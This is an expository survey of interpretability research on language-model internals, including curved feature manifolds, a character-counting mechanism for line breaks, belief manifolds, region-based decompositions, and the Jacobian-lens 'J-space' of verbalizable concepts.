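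Mudarisov and colleagues found that, from the first layer they measured, a vector was on average closer to its own final state than to those of other texts. Many of those other final states were still competitors, however, and under ordinary distance five of the six models had hundreds of them through much of the network. The identity of the last token accounted for part of the early difference in distance, which shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared only texts ending in the same token.

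The number of competitors generally fell with depth, but new ones appeared as others dropped out. This shows that the paths are not straight. For any competitor, we can draw a boundary halfway between it and the vector's own final state. A straight path to the final state can cross this boundary at most once, onto the final state's side, so it can never gain a new competitor. The same holds for angles, with a boundary through the origin.

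Direction can also improve while distance stays the same. Let r be the length of the current vector as a fraction of the final vector's length, and let c be the cosine between them. The squared distance, measured in units of the final length, is

r² + 1 − 2rc

With r = 0.4 and c = 0.2, this is 0.16 + 1 − 0.16 = 1. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.4, it is 0.64 + 1 − 0.64, which is also 1. The vector has turned towards its final direction, but it has also grown longer, so its distance from the final vector is unchanged. Mudarisov and colleagues found such plateaus in the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

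In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found evidence that the prediction is present in the residual stream before it lines up with the unembedding. They studied eight models with up to 32 billion parameters and trained a linear correction for each layer so that the unembedding could decode the stream there. In the earliest layers, the corrected readout already ranked the model's final choice first at about 20% of positions. The unembedding alone recovered almost nothing until roughly the last fifth of the network, where the layers wrote the winning token into the direction that the unembedding reads. Throughout the network, each layer's contribution was roughly perpendicular to the existing stream. In deeper models, most of the extra layers were part of a long middle phase that narrowed down the candidates.

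### The prediction direction

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) proposes that a model's current prediction organises the rest of the stream. The prediction direction is the unembedding vector of the model's top-ranked token, such as "Paris", so it changes from text to text, unlike a favoured coordinate.

Guda divides each stream vector into four perpendicular parts. P lies along the prediction direction, D along the few remaining directions in which the vectors vary most across a set of prompts, and S along the next few. F is everything else. In ten instruction-tuned models, D had an effective dimension of about 4 on short questions, and this did not clearly grow in wider models. It was larger for more varied prompts, so it is partly a property of the prompts.

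Guda tested what each part does by scrambling the directions within it at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the network. The output first changed at token position 1.17 on average for D, 5.63 for S and 22.86 for a random 12-dimensional subspace, counting from zero. Scrambling D also changed the kind of response in 42.3% of cases, for example from continuing a story to asking what the user wanted, compared with 8.8% for S.

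This is good evidence that high-variance directions have a strong and early effect on the output, but weaker evidence that the prediction direction organises them. D and S are both perpendicular to the prediction direction and differ only in how much the prompts vary along them. Removing one direction from a stream thousands of numbers wide may barely change which directions rank next. Guda compared the decomposition with one that ranked directions by variance alone. On one measure of how folded the geometry is, the simpler ranking reproduced 80% of the pattern for the most uniform prompts but only 46% for the most varied. A better control would replace the predicted token's direction with another token's, which Guda lists among the tests still to do.

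Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, their cosine is typically about 1/64, which corresponds to an angle of about 89°. Guda also reports that the prediction direction lies 84° to 87° from the main directions of variance, and treats this near-right angle as striking. But the prediction direction is slightly closer to those directions than a random one would be.

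### Why cosine similarity can mislead

A high cosine does not prove that two states have similar content. Suppose two stream vectors are (20, 1, 2) and (20, 2, −1). Their cosine is 400/405, or about 0.99, because both have the same large first coordinate, even though their remaining entries, (1, 2) and (2, −1), are perpendicular. Acharya and colleagues cite earlier findings that a few such coordinates, often linked to how common a token is, push activations into a narrow cone, so almost any two texts can look alike.

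Rotating the model spreads the extreme value over many coordinates, but the vectors still share the same long component, and their cosine does not change. Subtracting the average activation removes a component that is the same in every text, which would reveal the right angle here, but it does not remove an extreme coordinate that varies between texts.

Even after this correction, cosine weights all directions equally, while later layers may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. Two states with a cosine of 0.99 could still lead to different answers if the small difference between them lies along a direction to which later layers respond strongly. A researcher can check for this by swapping one state for the other and comparing the outputs. If that is impractical, reporting the cosine between unrelated texts at the same layer at least helps, since a score of 0.9 means little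 when unrelated texts score 0.88.

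## Concepts represented as curves and regions

A linear probe tests for a property along one direction, but no single direction preserves the order of something that repeats. Suppose a model placed the days of the week along a line, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. Sunday and Monday would be farther apart than any other two days. Moving to the next day would mean adding 1, except on Sunday, when it would mean subtracting 6. Starting the line at another day would move this break to a different pair of days but not remove it.

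If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, each day is a turn of about 51° from the next, including Sunday from Monday. In a simpler example with the four seasons, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) turns every season into the next one, including winter into spring. A probe along (1, 0) separates spring from autumn but returns 0 for both summer and winter, so reading the season takes two directions.

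Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in trained models. They grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. This revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that these models use the circles to add days or months to a date.

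Plotting two one-dimensional features together also gives a two-dimensional picture, so Engels and colleagues needed to define when a feature is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two features that never occur together. A circle can't be split into independent features, because each coordinate carries information about the other however we rotate the axes. On a circle of radius 1 centered at zero, for example, a point whose first coordinate is 0.5 must have a second coordinate of about 0.87 or −0.87. Engels and colleagues still regard a circle as linear in one sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

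A helix adds a straight axis to a circle. If a number's last digit sets its angle and its size sets its height, then 27 lies directly below 37, and 29 is close to 30. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models represented numbers on a helix and used it for addition. The 2025 study follows a curve through a whole computation, from the attention heads that build it to the output that depends on it.

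### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and old documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones to fit widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

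In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters, including its space and full stop, and only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. Predicting the line break therefore requires the current character count, the line width and the length of a word the model has not yet written.

A linear probe on the stream after layer 1 predicted the current count with an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. To check whether the model encodes the count along the probe's direction, the researchers averaged the layer-2 stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions held 95% of the variance of these averages, and within that subspace the averages formed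 a twisting curve rather than a straight line.

The two results are compatible. For example, if the state for the count n is (cos 30n°, sin 30n°, n), the states lie on a helix. A probe along the third coordinate recovers n exactly, even though the states also move in a circle. A high R² shows that a direction predicts the count, but the states may also vary along other directions.

A straight line would encode 150 counts poorly. Neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line was very long, and normalisation would undo much of the benefit of that length by giving long and short vectors the same length. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, the vectors for different counts can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

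The researchers had first found the count through a dictionary of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Ten features covered overlapping stretches of the curve, and the stretches were longer at higher counts. One feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activated both, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place.

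### Why the curve ripples

The average vectors for nearby counts have positive cosine similarity. As the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and it appears as ripples in the curve.

Ideally, each count's vector would resemble those of its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions but not with six. To see what happens when dimensions are scarce, take points on a circle and give the point at angle θ the five coordinates

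(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Two points separated by an angle Δ then have a cosine similarity of (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5. This is 1 when Δ is zero, 0 at 72°, −0.2 at 90° and 0.2 at 180°. The similarity rises again at large angles because waves of higher frequency are left out. Including them would make similarity fall off more sharply with angle, but would require more dimensions.

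The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. This suggests that packing many ordered values into few dimensions generally produces ripples. The ripples are also a form of interference between distant counts.

### Rotating one curve onto another

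The newline token at the end of each line represents that line's length as a position on a second curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this length with the current count. Each head computes a query from the current token and a key from the newline, and its matrices rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly greater length.

Suppose both curves are unit circles with 2° per character. A count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates counts by 16° moves the count of 42 to 100°, so its inner product with the width is 1, the maximum. The head moves a count of 12 to 40°, which is 60° from the width, so that inner product is 0.5. For any line width, the head responds most strongly eight characters before the end of the line.

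If count and width were represented as numbers on a straight line, multiplying them would not show when a line of text is nearly full. With a width of 50, the product is 42 × 50 = 2,100 at a count of 42 and 49 × 50 = 2,450 at a count of 49, and it keeps rising with the count. A linear map cannot fix this because it can only rescale and shift the numbers.

A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. For example, one head's output was almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to a curve on which each amount of remaining space has a distinct position. Two directions accounted for 92% of the variance of this curve.

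About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model needs to start a new line when the next word is longer than the remaining space. This arrangement lets a flat boundary separate positions that need a new line from those that don't, just as the line x = y on a graph separates points where x is smaller from points where it is larger. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random true line ending above a random other position 91% of the time.

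The count also comes from several heads. In the first layer, each important head writes almost along one direction, and only their sum is curved. These heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across two layers reach 0.97.

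### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the residual stream's component in that subspace at one early layer. The model became much worse at predicting newlines but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. Using only the six dimensions, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters from the stream and added the average vector for another count. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The edit also kept the count within its normal range.

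The account also led to a successful prediction about ordinary inputs. The researchers noticed that some counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the prose example, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the newline prediction failed. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads disrupted it more.

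Together, these experiments show that the subspace meets Yetman's conditions of behaviour and role. They are weaker evidence that the curve is continuous, because character counts are whole numbers and every edit moved the state to the average state for one of those counts.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. For table columns and the nesting depth of brackets, one direction accounted for over 90% of the variance in the average states. Indentation in Python code needed two or three directions. The size of a number, measured in powers of ten, needed four or five, and the averages did not lie in order.

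In Gemma 2 2B, the main direction for brackets may largely separate "no brackets" from "some brackets" rather than distinguish between depths, since the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical while depth 0 was clearly different. Indentation in Qwen3-4B is a closer parallel to the line-breaking study, since some heads strongly rearranged the states but kept them in order. Bassi and Tomar's ablations measured only probe accuracy, so they do not show whether the models use these subspaces.

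### Belief manifolds

Probability distributions are a better test of continuous curves because they vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They call the model's internal estimate a belief, in the statistical sense of a probability distribution over unknown quantities.

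The stream vectors at layer 14 traced a smooth curve when the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, and another when they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. A set of linear probes distinguished nine means with an accuracy that rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 did progressively worse on pairs further along the curve, so each probe was valid only for its own part of the curve.

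Earlier work predicts the shape of such beliefs from the process that generates the data. In a hidden Markov model, a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can track the probability of each hidden state. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and the next token has probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. After seeing that token, the observer should give A a probability of 0.8, before allowing for any move to a new state. With three hidden states, the probabilities add up to one, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that occur can form a fractal.

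Shai and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a transformer trained on such a process would reproduce this geometry, and they found the fractal in its residual stream. Engels and colleagues point out that this was a toy setting, but the result is still strong because the theory specified a complicated shape in advance.

A full set of beliefs quickly becomes too large to store. Ten independent processes with three hidden states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, so a joint distribution needs 59,048 numbers. Tracking each process separately takes two numbers per process, or 20 in total. According to Bassi and Tomar, Shai and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers learn such factored representations in perpendicular subspaces, and that the number of dimensions grows linearly when the factors are conditionally independent. In the line-breaking task, the remaining space and the word length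 also occupy perpendicular subspaces.

### Steering along a curve

If the states for a concept lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector can move a state off the curve. In the seasons example, the straight path from spring to autumn passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from summer and winter, while the path around the circle passes through summer.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the curve of means. They subtracted the average final-layer vector for a mean of 300 from the one for 700, and added part of the difference to states with a mean of 300. By the time the model's predictions centred on 500, they were much too spread out. Moving along a curve fitted through the averages shifted the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. A version that followed the probes instead of the activations worked only for means between about 300 and 500.

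*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the same comparison for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. Steering around the circle moved probability from Monday through each day in turn to Friday. Steering straight across the circle raised the probability of words that are not days. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce the smooth sequence of outputs, and found a path with a similar shape to the circle.

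These results are a good reason to steer along the curve when it is known, but they do not establish that the states between two days represent anything. A researcher draws the curve by joining seven averages, and any smooth curve through them includes activations that the model may never produce.

### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined those places, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the state for a day around the fitted circle at layer 2, in equal steps, and measured the effect near the end of the model. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also measured how much the later state responds to a tiny change in any direction. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found low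 sensitivity around states that occur naturally, so this pattern suggests that the model's states normally lie on the spokes and not in the gaps between them.

The model encodes the time of day mostly outside the circle of days, rather than in the gaps between them. Engels and colleagues found that early hours shift a day's state towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but it never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When a prompt asked the model for an hour, moving the day's state along the circle had almost no effect on the answer, but moving it along a direction outside the circle changed the answer by one or two hours.

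In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the states for the days of the week formed seven clusters with empty space between them. The gaps did not encode uncertainty between two days. Context moved all seven clusters together without rotating them.

This is consistent with Goodfire's result. Goodfire used questions whose answer is a day and steered close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes. Near the output, a state between Monday and Tuesday can split the probability between the two words, even if earlier layers never produce such a state. The circle also remains useful with seven separate states, because the same rotation can turn each day into the next. But the evidence counts against interpreting every point on the circle as a time in the week.

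### Dividing the space into regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, dropped the assumption that a direction means the same thing everywhere in activation space. They divided the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations for each division. Every region has a centre μ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W. Within the region, an activation is approximately

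x ≈ μ + Wz

where z holds ten strengths. If a region's centre is (10, 4, 0) and one of its directions is (0, 1, 1), the state (10, 6, 2) is the centre plus two units of that direction. The same direction need not mean anything in another region.

One region in Llama covered genres of film and fiction. Moving a state towards the region's centre made words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving it along the region's local directions favoured particular groups, such as fantasy or television. Larger concepts spread over several small regions, which together can follow a curved surface, as flat tiles can cover a dome. Of 670 regions checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

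To test whether the pieces matter to the model, the researchers used a benchmark that swaps the part of an activation thought to encode a property and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 74.0 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 74.3 |
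| Sparse autoencoder | 70.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 |
| Regions | 81.6 | 62.8 | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| DAS, a method trained for each property | 81.1 | 64.1 | 69.1 | 91.7 |

Regions clearly improved on the autoencoder, but the position of an answer remained hard to isolate. In Gemma, the regions' centres alone were enough for the three geographical properties. For multiple-choice questions, leaving out the local directions cut the score from 80% to 39%. So some information depends on which region a state is in, and some on where it lies within that region.

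Moving states towards a region's centre also steered the model better than using autoencoder features did in most settings, with about twice the median score in Gemma. Prompting did better than either. Shafran and colleagues report that people could interpret 96% of their decomposition, measured by the size of its parts, against 29% for autoencoders. That comparison is less informative, because the judges used a different procedure for each method and two large parts are easier to label than many small ones.

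### Are the curves made of simpler features?

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that purely linear accounts of concepts are often inadequate. The curves show that not every concept varies along one line, but an activation can still be written as a weighted sum of directions, because any point on a circle is cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times another. It remains unclear whether the directions in such a sum are features in their own right or only a way to describe a position on the curve.

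Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlated linear features can produce a circle. They trained an autoencoder on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia, and made it compress each list into 1,000 numbers. The autoencoder had no information about word order and no calendar problems to solve, but the vectors for the twelve months still formed a circle when the researchers plotted them along their two main directions.

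The months formed a circle because of how often they occur together. January occurs with December and February more often than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the strongest patterns of variation around the year are a cosine wave and a sine wave, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. The autoencoder also benefits from co-occurrences, such as that of "December" and "Christmas".

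The months in this autoencoder were still separate features. A linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, which would be impossible if they lay only in a plane, because two coordinates cannot encode twelve largely separate values. The flat circle was a projection of an arrangement in more dimensions. In a smaller test with 12 artificial features, the circle appeared when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions and disappeared when it had 12, enough for all the features to be perpendicular to each other.

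Correlation can't explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, with each pair of cities appearing only once. The network still arranged its vectors as a map. Linear probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the map's subspace was kept, and to 22% when that subspace was removed. Prieto and colleagues call the coordinates value-coding features, because they hold a quantity that the network uses in its computation. The months are presence-coding features, which indicate whether something occurs.

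*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every representation is a sum of a few features, called atoms, from one fixed and very large set. It proves that, if every combination of up to K atoms can vary freely, no other dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer features per text. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many features for some texts. The paper also proves that small dictionaries recover the most common atoms first. In tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

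Principal component analysis can recover a curved shape from the strengths of features alone, without their directions. Applied to the strengths of 12 month-related features, it recovered the curved arrangement of the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31". Applied to the strengths of eight colour-related features, it did the same for 374 colours. A curve therefore need not come from the way directions are arranged in the model.

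This shows that atoms and curves are compatible, but it is weak evidence that atoms are more basic. Peng and colleagues chose the features by inspection. More importantly, they trained the dictionary to reconstruct the original vectors, so if it does this well, the feature strengths must preserve most of the vectors' arrangement. Ten features, each covering an overlapping stretch of the character-count curve, also reconstruct that curve, and Gurnee and colleagues take this as grounds for treating features and curves as two descriptions of one object. The proof that atoms are unique doesn't show that they are more basic either, because it requires features to combine freely, and a token cannot be both 40 and 120 characters into its line.

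### An experiment that could separate them

The two accounts differ over whether the features can vary independently. If the features are atoms, one should sometimes change in strength without the others, and later layers should respond to that change in a meaningful way. If the curve is more basic, a single position on it determines the strength of every feature. The strengths of the features for 35–55 and 45–65 characters would then always have a fixed relation, and changing one alone would either have no effect or produce errors that correspond to no count.

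Researchers could test this by finding states in ordinary text where the usual relation between two features does not hold, and then reproducing the same change by intervention. The evidence is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found some character-count features that cover the same stretch of the curve but respond differently to narrow and wide lines, so these features encode more than a position on one curve. But dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. This fits the atomic theory's prediction of stable features and is evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries would keep cutting a curve into smaller pieces.

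The test for months of the year could use texts that mention two months at once. On a flat circle, January and July cancel, and so do April and October, so the two pairs would be indistinguishable. A model that distinguishes them and uses the difference must have features outside the plane. For days of the week, the seven spokes already favour separate states over a continuous circle. In Llama 3.2 1B, the model's predictions remain sensible at points between the means, which favours a curve.

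Another experiment could determine whether a circle comes from correlations between words or from a task that uses their order. Researchers could invent twelve words with a cyclic order and train one model on texts where neighbouring words occur together, without any questions about the order. They could train a second model on texts where every pair of words occurs together equally often, but include questions such as which word comes three places later. A circle in the first model would support Prieto and colleagues' explanation from correlation, while a circle in the second would show that the model had learned it for the task. Finding a circle for the months in an ordinary language model doesn't distinguish the explanations, because ordinary text both mentions neighbouring months together and involves calculations with their order.

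Both descriptions may predict every activation and the effect of every intervention equally well. If so, there would be no further fact about which one the model really uses, just as there is none about which rotation of the residual stream is correct. The vehicle would be the same set of states under either description, and a realist about representations could accept both.

The descriptions would still differ in how much they require of researchers. Gurnee and colleagues say that a list of features imposes a "complexity tax". Ten features for the count and ten for the width have 100 possible interactions in a boundary head, while the curves reduce these interactions to one rotation with a fixed offset. But researchers have to know which variable to plot before they can draw a curve. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with probes, because they only learned what to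 look for from the sparse features. Until then, they did not know that the model tracked the count and the width separately or that the width appeared only at newlines.

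## Internal states the model can put into words

A model that breaks its lines at the right width must track the number of characters in each line, but it may not be able to report that number. In July 2026, some of the researchers behind the line-breaking study published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a model can report a small part of what its residual stream contains, bring it up when instructed to, and reason with it, while most of the model's other processing goes on without it. Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they number its layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

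### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is an older way to read words from the middle of a network. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to a stream vector from layer l, skipping the layers after l. This works well near the end of the model. It can miss concepts in earlier layers, because the stream may carry a concept along one direction that later layers convert into another, and the unembedding reads only the second.

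The Jacobian lens estimates this conversion. If we slightly change the stream vector h(l, t), at layer l and position t, the final stream vectors at t and at later positions change too. For a very small change, the effect on the final vector at position t′ is a matrix multiplied by the change. This matrix, called the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every number in the final vector with respect to every number in h(l, t). The researchers averaged it:

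J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. To read a stream vector h, the lens computes

scores = U · norm(J(l)h)

where U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. If J(l) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 2), and layer l writes (1, 0) when a text implies a spider. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. Now suppose the later layers turn a change of (1, 0) into (1, 2) on one passage, leave it unchanged on another, and never alter a change of (0, 1). The average Jacobian over the two passages has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the Jacobian lens gives "spider" a score of 2.

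Averaging matters because a state's effect on the output can depend on the prompt. A spider state makes "eight" more likely when the question is how many legs a spider has, but not in most texts. The average mainly keeps the state's general tendency to make the model produce "spider" at some point.

Anthropic published outside experts' invited replies to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one reply, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured improvement therefore comes from including later positions, where the model may mention a concept that it does not write next.

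*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, whereas with the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24.

A third method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token best of the three, and the Jacobian lens predicts it worst, but the tuned lens's accuracy is a drawback for finding intermediate steps. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. Nanda explains that a regression, such as the tuned lens, learns what usually follows from a state, including conclusions the model has not yet reached, while a derivative, such as the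 Jacobian lens, measures only the effect of a tiny change.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Each row of U · J(l) is the lens vector for one token. In the example above, the lens vector for "spider" is (2, 2), and its inner product with (1, 0) gives the score of 2.

A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. The small transformer described at the start has 50,277 tokens and 768 dimensions, so its lens vectors could span the whole stream. Every activation could then be written as a weighted sum of lens vectors in many different ways, and their span would exclude no activation.

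The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where the v's are any k lens vectors, none of the c's is negative, and k is usually no more than 25. This is a sparse combination of features, with the features restricted to tokens. Each choice of k lens vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is all these cones together.

Three lens vectors might lie 120° apart in a plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If k is 1, the J-space consists of the three rays from the origin through these vectors. It contains the first two vectors but not their sum, (0.5, 0.87), so it is not a subspace. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space. For (2, 1), this is (2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). If k were 2, the J-space would be the whole plane, so in this example it excludes points only because k is small.

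### How much it holds, and in which layers

*J-Space* estimates how many lens vectors are active at once by rebuilding activations from more and more of them, until the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The paper warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information.

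A set of 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in a given layer. When all 80 words on a list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The J-space seems to have represented the category, spread over the words that belong to it.

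In the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they name concepts that persist over several tokens, and after that they become predictions of the next token. The early noise might only mean that the average Jacobian works poorly so far from the output, so the researchers also ran a test without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of a country with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This test shows that something changes at that depth, but not that the change concerns words.

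### Swapping one concept for another

The central experiments swap two concepts in "lens coordinates", which are the amounts of each concept's lens vector in the state. If the lens vectors for two words are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the state (5, 3) is 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1). Swapping the amounts gives 3(1, 0) + 2(1, 1), or (5, 2). In a real residual stream, the swap leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

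Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from the "spider" vector already containing some of the answer, since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

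A vector outside the J-space might still do the same job. To check, the researchers built other vectors for the same concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involved or implied each concept. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. One test used two-step questions. Another asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and counted how often the swapped-in item reached the model's top five answers. The success rates, in percent, were:

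| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the naming test and about 10–15% in the other test. The last row suggests that the remainder has its effect mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This is the best evidence for the paper's claim, because the averaged vectors were not derived from the vocabulary.

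If many later steps can use the same state, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded only 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers.

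Nanda and two collaborators repeated several experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens computed from 25 passages. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported and a clearer one on questions in other languages. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks the cause could be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suggests that these questions were too easy. "Paris" may be close to "France" plus a direction for capitals, so swapping the countries would also swap the capitals without any second step. He accepts the main claim because of the results from Claude, so the evidence for two-step reasoning still comes largely from one company's models.

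Instructions also change what the J-space contains. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens ranked "nine" highly partway through the word "crookedly", and then "seven" in later layers. It is less clear that the model controls these contents deliberately. Mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added little. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it. Calling the concept irrelevant was more effective at keeping it out.

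### What the model can do without it

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language in lens coordinates. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

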